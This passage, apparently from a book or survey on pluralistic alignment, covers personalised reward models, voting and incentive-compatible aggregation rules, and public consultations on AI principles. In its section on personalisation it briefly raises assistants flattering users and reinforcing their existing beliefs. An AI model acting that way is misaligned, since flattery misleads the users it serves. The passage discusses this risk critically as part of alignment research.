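The reward model can also learn to ignore the latent variable and produce one reward function for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when each user supplies little data and the reward model is very flexible. For each annotator, they add an imaginary one who makes the opposite choices. The network has to place the two at mirrored positions in the latent space, which it can't do if it ignores who is choosing. In their experiments, this reduced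 the problem and improved predictions.

A simpler approach assumes that people's rewards are different mixtures of the same few components. In *LoRe* (2025), the reward for user *n* is

r_n(y) = w_n1·v_1(y) + w_n2·v_2(y) + … + w_nK·v_K(y)

where v_1 to v_K are K reward functions shared by everyone and the weights w_n belong to the user. The developer first fits the shared functions and all the annotators' weights together, using comparisons labelled by annotator. For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only K numbers.

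Suppose one component scores answers by how much sharing they recommend. The 73% who favour pooled finances would put a positive weight on it, and the other 27% would need a negative one. *LoRe* doesn't allow negative weights, so it would need another component that rewards independence. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights so that one user can dislike what another likes.

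Fitting so few numbers takes little data. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new user's weights. This agrees with the theoretical analysis in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), where the amount of data each user has to provide depends on the number of shared components, not the much larger number of features that describe a response. But the original annotators must differ enough to reveal every component. If they were all young city-dwellers, there may be no set of weights that describes what an elderly farmer wants.

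| Method | What the training data must record | What a new user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | How people split on each pair | Nothing, or a choice of policy |
| Group-based policy | Each annotator's groups | Group membership |
| Latent variable | Which comparisons share an annotator | A few comparisons |
| Low-rank rewards | Which comparisons share an annotator | About ten comparisons |

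Personal reward models can also help choose one response for everyone. In Freedman's proposal, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule determines the winner. When society's values change, the developer fits weights for a new set of people and adds their reward models to the jury, without retraining the language model. But the shared components stay fixed, so the jury's rankings can't reflect a moral concern that didn't affect anyone's choices in the original data.

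### How far personalisation should go

Disagreement between users still matters even if a system can learn what each user wants from ten comparisons. In the couple's case, suppose one partner favours pooled finances, the other favours separate accounts, and each asks a personalised assistant, which recommends what that partner already favours. Both come away more convinced than before, but they still have to run one household together.

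Halpern and colleagues raise this worry more generally, noting that personalisation may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. Personal reward models may be especially prone to this problem, because a user's taste for flattery has little effect on the policy when a developer pools everyone's choices, but no other users' choices offset it in her own reward model.

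Defenders of personalisation can reply that a single policy also narrows information, because it gives everyone the same few answers. Training against one reward tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses, so a view held by a third of the population may almost disappear from them. Defenders can also point out that many people want an assistant to challenge them. This is a good reason to ask users directly whether they want to be challenged, or to collect their judgements after they have seen the consequences, as the hindsight experiment did. It gives less support to learning from immediate reactions, since people may enjoy agreement more than they would endorse it on reflection.

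Personalisation also leaves out everyone except the user. The woman who gambles in the earlier example might prefer an assistant that hides the account balance from her partner, and her personal reward function gives his interests no weight unless she does. Many requests affect only the person who makes them, and the case for following that person's preferences is strong there. But leaving others out matters a great deal when the request affects them, as when a landlord asks how to remove a tenant.

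Finally, some answers shouldn't vary with taste. The safe dose of a medicine is the same for users who like bold advice and users who like caution. A natural approach is to personalise only within common limits. The system applies the same tests of accuracy and safety to every answer, then uses the user's own reward function to choose among those that pass. These tests should be strict requirements rather than another term in the reward, because the large rewards fitted to a user with consistent choices could outweigh a safety term.

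This seems the best compromise, but someone has to decide where the limits are. The law determines whether a joint account makes both partners liable for an overdraft, but the couple can decide for themselves whether to open one. Whether separate finances are bad for a marriage falls somewhere in between, because people disagree about both the evidence and what a good marriage is. Personalising tone, detail and advice about someone's own life is fairly safe. The case for a common policy gets stronger as an answer makes more claims about the world or has more effect on other people.

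### When it pays to exaggerate

The methods so far assume that people report their preferences honestly. Park and colleagues point out that in online ratings, someone can give an extreme score to pull the average towards her own view. Suppose a developer asks three annotators how often a model should recommend pooled finances, and averages their answers. Their honest answers are 20%, 40% and 60%, which average 40%. If the third annotator says 100% instead, the average rises to 53%, much closer to the 60% she wants. If the developer used the median, the result would be 40% in both cases.

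Max-min training creates a different incentive to lie if people report their rewards directly, because they can gain by understating them. In the example with a 10% minority, the policy gave each answer half the time. If the minority understates both of its rewards by 0.5, it looks worse off, and the policy gives its preferred answer 75% of the time. Personalisation largely removes the incentive to lie, because a user who misreports her tastes makes her own assistant worse.

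Some rules make honesty the best strategy even when one policy serves everyone. The simplest is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows her preference. A lie affects the outcome only when the liar is picked, and then it gives her something she likes less. In the majority-cycle example, this rule gives the pooled answer 40% of the time, the mixed answer 35% and the separate answer 25%. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that, under their assumption about features, one model that answers with some randomness can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, so the developer doesn't need to store a model for each person.

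A rule that people can't influence by exaggerating also can't respond when they really do care more. In the Pell Grant example, always mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 1.2. A random dictatorship mentions it only 20% of the time, for a gain of 0.24. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a rule can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare. In their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because a small group with a very strong preference rarely opposed an almost indifferent majority.

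The same researchers studied a wider family of honest rules called *voting by issues*. Each pair of responses gets a separate vote. Only which response each person picks counts, and extra support for a response can never hurt it. RLHF belongs to this family if annotators never make mistakes and the model faces the same pairs that they judged. The earlier example, in which 70% of annotators could gain by lying about the mixed answer, was different because training looked for the best of several responses, so a vote on one pair could affect the result for another.

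Another option is to charge annotators based on what they report. Park and colleagues have annotators report how much they like each answer as a set of probabilities, and use ideas from auction theory to set the charges so that annotators do best by reporting truthfully. Their rule also maximises total welfare, which random dictatorship generally doesn't. But it assumes that annotators weigh money against the model's behaviour in a known way. A company that wanted a chatbot to recommend its products might be willing to pay the charge.

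### Who chooses the rule

The choice of rule can matter as much as the data. In the majority cycle, the pooled answer wins if the rule picks the answer with the most first places. It also wins an instant run-off, which eliminates the separate answer and passes its votes to the pooled one. The Borda count picks the mixed answer. Under the Copeland rule, all three tie, and the two lotteries give different probabilities again. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that power over weights and welfare floors belongs to whoever sets them, and that choosing annotators for ordinary RLHF already sets the weights.

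Two companies have asked the public what rules their AI should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, used an online platform to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The voters fell into two main opinion groups. The researchers kept the statements with support in both groups, removed duplicates, and rewrote what remained as principles for constitutional AI.

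The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution and found the two models similar in ability and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude models. Requiring support from both groups is itself a voting rule, and it left out the statements people disagreed on most.

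In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from several countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked responses to prompts that involved contested values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied, and reported that people mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, staff drafted changes, adopted some and put off others. The changes they put off included proposals to allow more political content tailored to individuals and erotica for adults.

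Participants in both exercises could influence the principles, but the companies chose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Neither company had to accept the result. If the public had asked for max-min training or a limit on personalisation, neither procedure had a way to turn that request into a training objective.
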